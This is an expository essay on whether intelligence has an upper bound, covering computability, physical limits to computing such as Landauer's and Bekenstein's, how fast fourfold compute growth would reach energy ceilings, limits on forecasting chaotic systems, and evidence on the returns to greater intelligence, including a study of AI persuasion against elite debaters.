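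Undecidable problems limit intelligence less than they seem to. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, but people and machines can tell for many particular programs. Yampolskiy is surely right that a machine could be superintelligent without solving problems that nobody can solve.

Intractable problems are solvable in principle but take far too much computing. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a year of fourfold growth in computing power allows just two more items. In some problems, the work grows faster. Finding the shortest route between 20 places by trying every order takes 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 calculations, and one more place multiplies the work by 21. At fourfold annual growth, computing power takes more than two years to increase that much (ln 21 / ln 4 = 2.2). Going from 100 places to 101 takes more than three years.

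In practice, delivery companies use much better methods than this and accept a route that is nearly the shortest. Genewein and colleagues note that the theoretical limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions can do well with much less computing. But Walsh (2016) warns in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, or even approximately.

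### How close are people to the limit?

None of these theorems shows how close human intelligence is to a limit. Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, sees no reason to think either that it is at or near the limit or that the limit is far beyond us. He suggests that complex systems may have limits beyond those set by physics. For example, the link between the size of primates' brains and the size of their groups suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh still expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that there would be runaway growth.

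Yampolskiy replied that limits exist but may be too distant to affect what anyone observes. He also suggested, far more speculatively, that the physical constants that set these limits might change faster than machines approach the limits. Neither man offered a way to estimate how distant the limits are.

They also disagreed about whether endless improvement leads to unlimited intelligence. Walsh pointed out that it needn't: if a machine's first improvement adds half of its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never more than double. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... This is true, but a machine following this series would need over 12,000 improvements to reach ten times its original intelligence, and a million improvements would take it only to about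 14 times.

Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms. He sees no good argument that people should be near the top of this scale. But he raises the possibility that we are already close to the best achievable at reaching our goals, because behaviour that looked irrational has often made sense once observers understood the goal. He doubts this but can't rule it out.

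The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal, so they can in principle understand anything that any mind could. A machine might have more speed and memory, but people can extend their own with technology. If he is right, the gap between dogs and people is no evidence for a similar gap above us, because people have already crossed the threshold to universality and there is no further one to cross.

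Yampolskiy gives a related argument from computer science. A person following rules with unlimited paper and time can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and is in this sense as powerful as any computer. An ordinary laptop with enough memory has the same power, but that doesn't make it intelligent. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but the hard part of intelligence is finding the right program. Legg proved that the most powerful predictors must contain a great deal of information, and he notes that for some sequences a predictor can't acquire that information just by observing the sequence.

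Even if Deutsch is right, speed could make an enormous practical difference. A language model that uses all of its trillion parameters needs about two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one fragment of a word. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 60,000 years to do them.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, think groups of AI systems are unlikely to plateau near the human level. They base this on practical advantages such as speed and copying, not on the Legg–Hutter score. Deutsch could accept these advantages and still insist that machines will never understand anything that people couldn't, in principle, understand. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. A machine could do that by running faster and in more copies, even without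 any kind of understanding that people lack. Its limit would then depend on how much computing power it could get.

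## What ceiling does physics set, and how soon would fourfold growth reach it?

Physics limits computing through energy, matter and the time signals take to travel. The limits on what a kilogram of matter can compute are too remote to matter much in practice, but the limit on energy is much nearer. If computing power grew fourfold a year, computers could need the sun's entire output within a few decades.

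### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A circuit called an AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, nobody can tell from it which of three possible pairs of inputs went in, so the gate has lost information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that this loss has a minimum cost. Information that disappears from a circuit has to go somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Each lost bit costs at least

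E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Erasing bits is cheaper in the cold, but refrigerating the computer uses at least as much energy as it saves. Only naturally cold surroundings, such as deep space, would help.

A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because the output reveals the input. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that not every operation requires this minimum energy, although the mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every operation did. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps. It keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards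 to clear its memory without erasing anything.

Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. The method needs extra memory and steps, and a computer still has to erase its errors, which takes at least Landauer's minimum energy for each wrong bit. So reversible computing could reduce energy use far below the limit for ordinary chips, but not to zero.

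How far today's chips are from Landauer's limit depends on which bit erasures we count. An article from the University of Chicago's business school describes a study that treats a token (the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step) as 12 bits. By that count, today's chips use about 5 × 10^19 times the minimum energy. But a model with a trillion parameters does about two trillion operations to produce a token. If each operation erases ten bits, chips use about 30 million times the minimum. One estimate in a forum discussion, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, implied a million erasures per operation, which a participant found excessive. At that rate, chips would use only about 300 times the minimum.

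Erasing ten bits per operation is close to the logical minimum, because an operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases eight bits, plus a few in intermediate steps. Engineers may not be able to build a circuit that erases so few.

### What a kilogram of matter could do

The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. To flip a bit, the physical system that stores it must change into a distinguishably different state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds for this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Spreading the energy over more gates makes each gate slower in proportion, so the limit is the same for every design:

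operations per second ≤ 2E / (πħ)

Lloyd applied Margolus and Levitin's theorem to all the energy in one kilogram of matter, using E = mc², and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. Critics said Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time, so the theorem is a firmer basis for a limit.

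Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" needs extreme assumptions. It turns its entire mass into energy, so its memory resembles a plasma at about a billion degrees, and its operators control every particle. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun's output, to flow through a one-litre box.

For ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's limit falls to about 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for the ultimate laptop three to nine orders of magnitude below Lloyd's, but hardly changes the figure for ordinary matter.

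A conventional computer would run out of power long before it reached either limit. If each of those 10^40 operations erased a single bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, about 165 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Landauer's limit and the energy supply therefore constrain such computers first.

Lloyd's machine would be 40 orders of magnitude faster than laptops that did 10^10 operations a second. He calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close that gap, but thought the law highly unlikely to last that long. Fourfold annual growth would close the gap in 66 years.

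### Memory and distance

Physics also limits memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimated that his laptop could actually store only about 2 × 10^31, because he counted the states of hot radiation filling that volume. A black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit exactly, but a one-kilogram black hole is so tiny that it would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits.

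Bekenstein's limit is probably sound, but according to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026), it holds only if several conjectures about quantum gravity are true. One of them rules out storing unlimited information by using an unlimited number of particle types.

The links between chips can also limit a computer's output, however fast the chips are. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Claude Shannon's theorem on communication channels to AI hardware. Under this theorem, a link's capacity grows in proportion to its bandwidth, but only with the logarithm of its signal strength.

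No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip billions of times while a signal crossed the box. A message takes at least 40 milliseconds to cross the Earth and about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit around the sun. Bigger computers can therefore work on more things at once, as a large organisation does, but they aren't faster at a problem in which each step depends on the one before.

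### How much room is left?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that Forethought calls rough, estimates how much further effective compute could grow. It considers chip production, chip efficiency and software separately, and ignores human obstacles such as regulation.

Forethought measures production by the energy that chips use. When it wrote, AI chips consumed 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and it thought their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000-fold growth. Capturing the sun's entire output would allow a further billion-fold increase, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light.

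Forethought takes today's chips to do about 10^13 operations per joule, and cites Epoch AI's estimate that today's technology could become about 200 times more efficient. If each operation required ten bit erasures, Landauer's limit would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is about three million times today's figure, which Forethought rounds down to six orders of magnitude. If each operation required a million erasures, efficiency could rise only 30-fold.

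Software is the most speculative part. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If the model's operations were as useful as the brain's, its training would be 100,000 times, or 5 orders of magnitude, less efficient than human learning. The brain isn't the best possible learner either, since people spend little of their lives in concentrated study and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for reasons like these, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

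The first part of this estimate depends on how much compute a model needs to match a person. If 10^27 operations were enough, the gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. The second part is mostly judgement, so I put much less weight on the 12 than on the energy figures.

### From room to years

At fourfold annual growth, each factor of ten takes ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years. The table converts Forethought's estimates into time, assuming the sources are used up one after another.

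| Source of growth | Room | Years at fourfold growth | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy captured on Earth | 300,000-fold | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| The rest of the sun's output | a billionfold | 14.9 | 24.0 |
| Chip efficiency, up to Landauer's limit | a millionfold | 10.0 | 34.0 |
| Software (effective compute only) | 10^12-fold | 19.9 | 53.9 |

If growth came only from producing more chips, computing would use all the energy captured on Earth in about nine years and the sun's entire output about fifteen years later. In practice chips would also become more efficient. If their efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, energy use would grow only 2.7-fold a year. It would then reach the limit of energy captured on Earth in almost 13 years and the sun's entire output in year 34, at about the time chips reached Landauer's limit. Reversible computing could extend the growth,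 but each further thousandfold gain in efficiency would add only five years.

Effective compute has been growing faster than fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that another decade of tenfold annual growth would multiply it by 10 billion. For every AI system that runs today, developers could then run more copies than there are people. Forethought puts the total room for growth on Earth at 23 orders of magnitude, and that decade would use up 10 of them. Even with all of the sun's energy, tenfold growth could last only about 32 years.

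These dates are less uncertain than the estimates behind them. Even if Forethought's figure for energy on Earth is off by a factor of a thousand, the date at fourfold annual growth moves by only five years. Yampolskiy may be right that the physical limits are too far away for anyone to reach, but only if growth slows a great deal first.

A separate calculation gives similar dates. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, start from humanity's total energy use and find how long it would take to reach various physical limits:

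t = ln(limit / present use) / r

Here r is the continuous growth rate, which is ln 4 = 1.386 for fourfold annual growth. The sunlight that strikes the Earth is about 8,600 times humanity's present energy use, so at that rate energy use would match it in 6.5 years and match the sun's whole output in 22. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share at 1.5 percent of electricity in 2024, or roughly a 400th of all energy. AI's use alone would therefore take about four years longer to reach each limit, for totals of 11 and 26 years, close to Forethought's 9 and 24.

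Nuclear fusion wouldn't change this much. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that can fuel fusion, for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use quadrupled every year, the deuterium would last less than 18 years. Waste heat would become a problem much sooner, because fusion adds new heat to the Earth, while solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed it anyway. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the planet would reach the boiling point of water after about seven years. By their formula, waste heat alone would warm it by three degrees after four years.

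### Could anyone build that fast?

Even if physics allows production to grow 300,000-fold, people and machines might not be able to build factories and power plants fast enough to get there in nine years. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, robots that build more robots could double in number in about a year, which is growth of 100 percent a year. If robots became twice as easy to make, their number would double every six months, or grow fourfold a year. At one doubling a year, growth would take 18 years instead of nine to reach the limit on energy captured on Earth.

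Energy use has actually grown far more slowly. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, AI's power demand has risen by about 16 percent a year over the last five years. If humanity's total energy use grew at that rate, it would match the sun's output in about 200 years.

The physical ceiling is therefore too distant to limit growth in the next five years. Growing fourfold a year would multiply compute by about a thousand in that time, and Forethought's estimates leave room for more than a hundred-billionfold increase on Earth. But even if chips became 1.5 times as efficient each year, AI would need about 135 times as much electricity, or 13 to 40 percent of the world's present supply on Forethought's starting figures. Shortages of money, chips and power lines would stop that growth long before physical limits would.

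*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly concludes that physical limits are very unlikely to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century, because we are too far from them. This is compatible with the dates above, because an economy can grow explosively for years without compute growing fourfold every year until 2060.

### Beyond the sun

There are about 200 billion stars in our galaxy. If computers could use all of them at once, fourfold growth could continue for another 19 years. But a spacecraft can't travel faster than light, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

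Ord describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic". A civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light fills a sphere whose radius grows steadily, so its volume grows with the cube of time, and so, roughly, does the number of stars in it. After ten years of expansion, the volume grows by 33 percent over the next year. After 100 years it grows by 3 percent, and after 1,000 years by 0.3 percent. Exponential growth at any fixed rate eventually exceeds cubic growth.

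According to Nachtrieb and Smith's equations, a civilisation with radius X must expand its boundary at a speed of rX/3 to keep growing at a continuous rate r. For fourfold annual growth, this speed exceeds the speed of light once the radius passes 2.2 light-years. The nearest star beyond the sun is 4.2 light-years away, so travel to other stars couldn't sustain fourfold growth for even a year.

### Does a limit on compute limit intelligence?

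A finite supply of compute limits intelligence only if the intelligence each unit of compute can produce is also limited. Otherwise, better software could keep making the same machines more intelligent forever.

Bekenstein's result sets such a limit for a machine of fixed size and energy. The machine's memory is finite, so it can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the highest score on any fixed scale of intelligence. Legg's theorem shows that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A predictor that fits in Lloyd's one-litre laptop therefore can't learn all sequences up to a complexity much above roughly 10^31 bits.

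Learning by brute force would reach a limit much earlier. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* treats the universe as a computer whose energy limits how many operations it can perform. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, uses Lloyd's estimate that it has performed at most 10^120 operations so far. A learner that searched through possible explanations with no prior knowledge would need about twice as many operations for each extra bit in the correct explanation. With all 10^120 operations, it could be sure of finding only explanations shorter than about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text. Özkural concludes that intelligent systems must build on what they have already learned, as people and today's AI systems do.

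The physical ceiling is far above us. A human brain runs on about 20 watts (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). At that efficiency, the sun's output could power about 2 × 10^25 brains, more than two quadrillion for every person alive. This figure doesn't measure how much more intelligent those brains would be together than one brain.

AI may never get close to that ceiling. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of its compute. He adds that progress could stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI system that starts the process, or because training data lacks information that nobody has written down.

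## Does greater intelligence keep producing greater results?

More intelligence does not always get more done, and the question of whether intelligence has an upper bound matters in practice mainly because people assume otherwise. Nobody can improve on perfect play in a solved game like checkers. Most real problems are not like that, but in some a huge gain in intelligence brings a small gain in results, and others involve waiting that even a brilliant planner can't avoid.

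### Forecasting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, such as the weather or three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's data about today's weather contain an error of size e₀, the error doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E. The forecast then lasts

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

days. Halving the initial error adds one doubling time, however good the forecast already was. Cutting it a thousandfold adds about ten doubling times, because 2^10 is 1,024. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise let the forecaster see only ten days further ahead. If precision improved fourfold every year, the forecast would get two days longer every year, so exponential growth in precision gives linear growth in foresight. For this reason Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay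 on what AI could achieve, expects even incredibly powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only marginally further ahead than people and computers do now.

There may be a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, even though the formula doesn't include one. Many meteorologists think errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving added a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter of a day and so on, even near-perfect measurements would add no more than two days.

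The limit for daily weather forecasts is usually estimated at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Newer models have changed the estimate only modestly. One study found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts between the tropics and the polar regions to about 15 days. Other studies compared runs of the same model that started from nearly identical conditions. The runs resembled each other more than chance would predict for 17 days there and for more than 20 days in the tropics.

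Vonich and Hakim then tried to exceed the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting data to make the forecast match the weather that followed as closely as possible. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average. In a smaller group of forecasts, adjusted over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. At most, the experiment shows that some set of starting data would produce a useful month-long forecast.

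The researchers are no longer confident that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit. When they put the same adjusted starting data into Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error fell by at most 21 percent, on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast that day. Many of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. In November, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This cut the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the data. Correcting the model separately for each day cut it by 87 percent, but a procedure with that much freedom may just be fitting one stretch of weather.

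Predicting only a short way ahead can still be enough to control something. A cyclist can't predict a wobble ten minutes ahead, but only has to correct each one as it happens. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes this point about the Wright brothers in an opinion piece in The Korea Times. They were bicycle mechanics who built an unstable aircraft that the pilot constantly corrected. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but his inherently stable aircraft fell into the Potomac. Mukunda concludes that intelligence needs fast, clear feedback. That seems right, though the Wrights' decision to rely on feedback was also a cleverer idea than Langley's.

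### Waiting for experiments and factories

Extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei uses this example to introduce what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a task when everything else stays the same. The economist Jones opens a paper on AI with the same passage.

Amodei lists five things that limit the returns to greater intelligence. Processes in the outside world take time, and a smarter biologist can't make cells grow faster just by being smarter. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and a reluctance to change. The laws of physics also set limits.

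We can work out the effect of the first limit. Suppose a project needs n rounds of experiments, and each round takes w years of waiting and h years of thinking. If AI thinks s times as fast as people, the project takes

T = n × (w + h/s)

years. With ten rounds, and six months each of waiting and thinking, people need ten years. Infinitely fast thinking would reduce this only to five. But a more intelligent researcher might also choose better experiments and learn more from each one. If four rounds were enough, the project would take two years. Speed alone soon stops helping, while better judgement can keep reducing the number of rounds until only the unavoidable ones remain.

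Amodei thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would require at least a hundredfold speed-up. The difference is that millions of AI copies could run many projects at once, but no project can finish before its experiments do.

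Amodei supports the tenfold figure with the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. These are reasonable arguments that biology is short of insight, but they don't establish a factor of ten, which Amodei calls a guess. Successful researchers may also make repeated discoveries partly because success brings them better laboratories.

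Mukunda is more sceptical, and his main example is the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer, Richard Feynman and other famous physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb couldn't have been made without scientists, but that they couldn't have made it alone.

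The example shows that a design is useless without factories, but it's weaker evidence that more intelligence would have achieved little. The 4 percent is only what the government would have saved if the physicists had worked for nothing. Finding a cheaper way to enrich uranium would have cut the 80 percent.

Amodei also argues that a limit that is fixed this year may give way later, because intelligence can be used to build a larger particle accelerator or to develop cell experiments that replace slower animal experiments. He expects intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and later to overcome most obstacles except physical laws. The constraints still determine how fast progress happens, since someone has to build the accelerator before anyone can use its data. He expects AI to improve itself too, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine once other things limit progress.

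### Were human experts near the limit?

Limits on prediction would stop AI from achieving much more than people only if people were already close to those limits. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) used research on human expertise to examine whether they are, in response to writers who argued that intelligence must soon stop being useful because uncertainty accumulates as we look ahead. He accepts that such limits exist but finds that in practice they "do not seem to pose much of a meaningful upper bound" on AI.

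His best evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Russian forces would enter the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv by a certain date. The best participants, called superforecasters, made more accurate predictions than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, even though most questions were outside the superforecasters' expertise. Their predictions 300 days ahead were also more accurate than the other participants' predictions 100 days ahead.

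The contest measured accuracy by the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. On the version used, zero is perfect and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 65 percent every time. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to 57 percent. By the end of the second year, superforecasters had improved to 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent.

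They managed this in a few hours a day, so they can't have considered vastly more possibilities than everyone else. Sotala thinks AI could go further. Research he cites suggests that people can hold only about three causes and six steps in a mental simulation, while computer models already handle thousands of variables. AI could also follow several lines of enquiry at once and correct its model whenever a forecast failed.

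This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters, and even analysts, were well below the limit. It doesn't show how far above the superforecasters the limit lies. The contest also covered only events months away. In an earlier 15-year study of long-term political forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI with top human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

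The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The shifts below are in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

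| Persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was higher than AI's average. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

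AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It answered with 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Tripling the claims added about four points, so if this pattern continued, tripling them again to around 110 would add about four more, assuming people could read them all. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

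Most of the effect also wore off. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. If intelligence means the ability to reach goals, speed is part of it, so the study does show that champions were not at the limit in text conversations between strangers. But it gives little reason to expect a mind with much deeper understanding to be vastly more persuasive.

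### Which tasks reward more intelligence?

Mathematics is the clearest case of a task with fast feedback and checkable answers. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is its hardest set of research-level problems. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43 in the meantime, but the gain is far too large for those changes to explain.

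New proofs would show that AI can go beyond mathematicians in a way that a nearly perfect score on problems with known answers can't. OpenAI announced in September that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda opens his article with this announcement, but a developer's own claim isn't independent confirmation. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, and requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before awarding it.

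In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result is new and interesting. Even if only a fraction of the proofs hold up, they will be strong evidence that more intelligence keeps producing greater results in mathematics.

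When experiments limit the speed of progress, greater intelligence helps most by making results easier to detect. Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug three times as effective needs only about a ninth as many. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. But if AI invented a treatment that doubled the human lifespan, people might not know for decades that it had worked, unless researchers also found a reliable early sign of slower ageing.

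In other tasks, outcomes have so far looked mostly random to everyone who has tried to predict them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, include forecasting individual share prices and long-term political events in this group. In their example, the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody could have said how.

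A field can look unpredictable when its experts just lack feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review that found good expert performance in professions such as weather forecasting, chess and accounting, and poor performance among court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Many intelligence analysts never learn whether they were right. Superforecasters did better on similar questions, so those questions can't have been entirely unpredictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

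Intelligence can help even with a very noisy task if someone can repeat it often enough. A trader who is right 51 percent of the time has almost no advantage on one bet, but she has about a 98 percent chance of coming out ahead over 10,000 equal, independent bets. This may be why Mukunda counts financial markets among the places where AI does well, although Kahneman and Klein consider individual share prices almost unpredictable. But the trader profits only while she knows something the market price doesn't yet reflect. If her competitors buy equally good AI, her advantage could disappear even though everyone's forecasts have improved.
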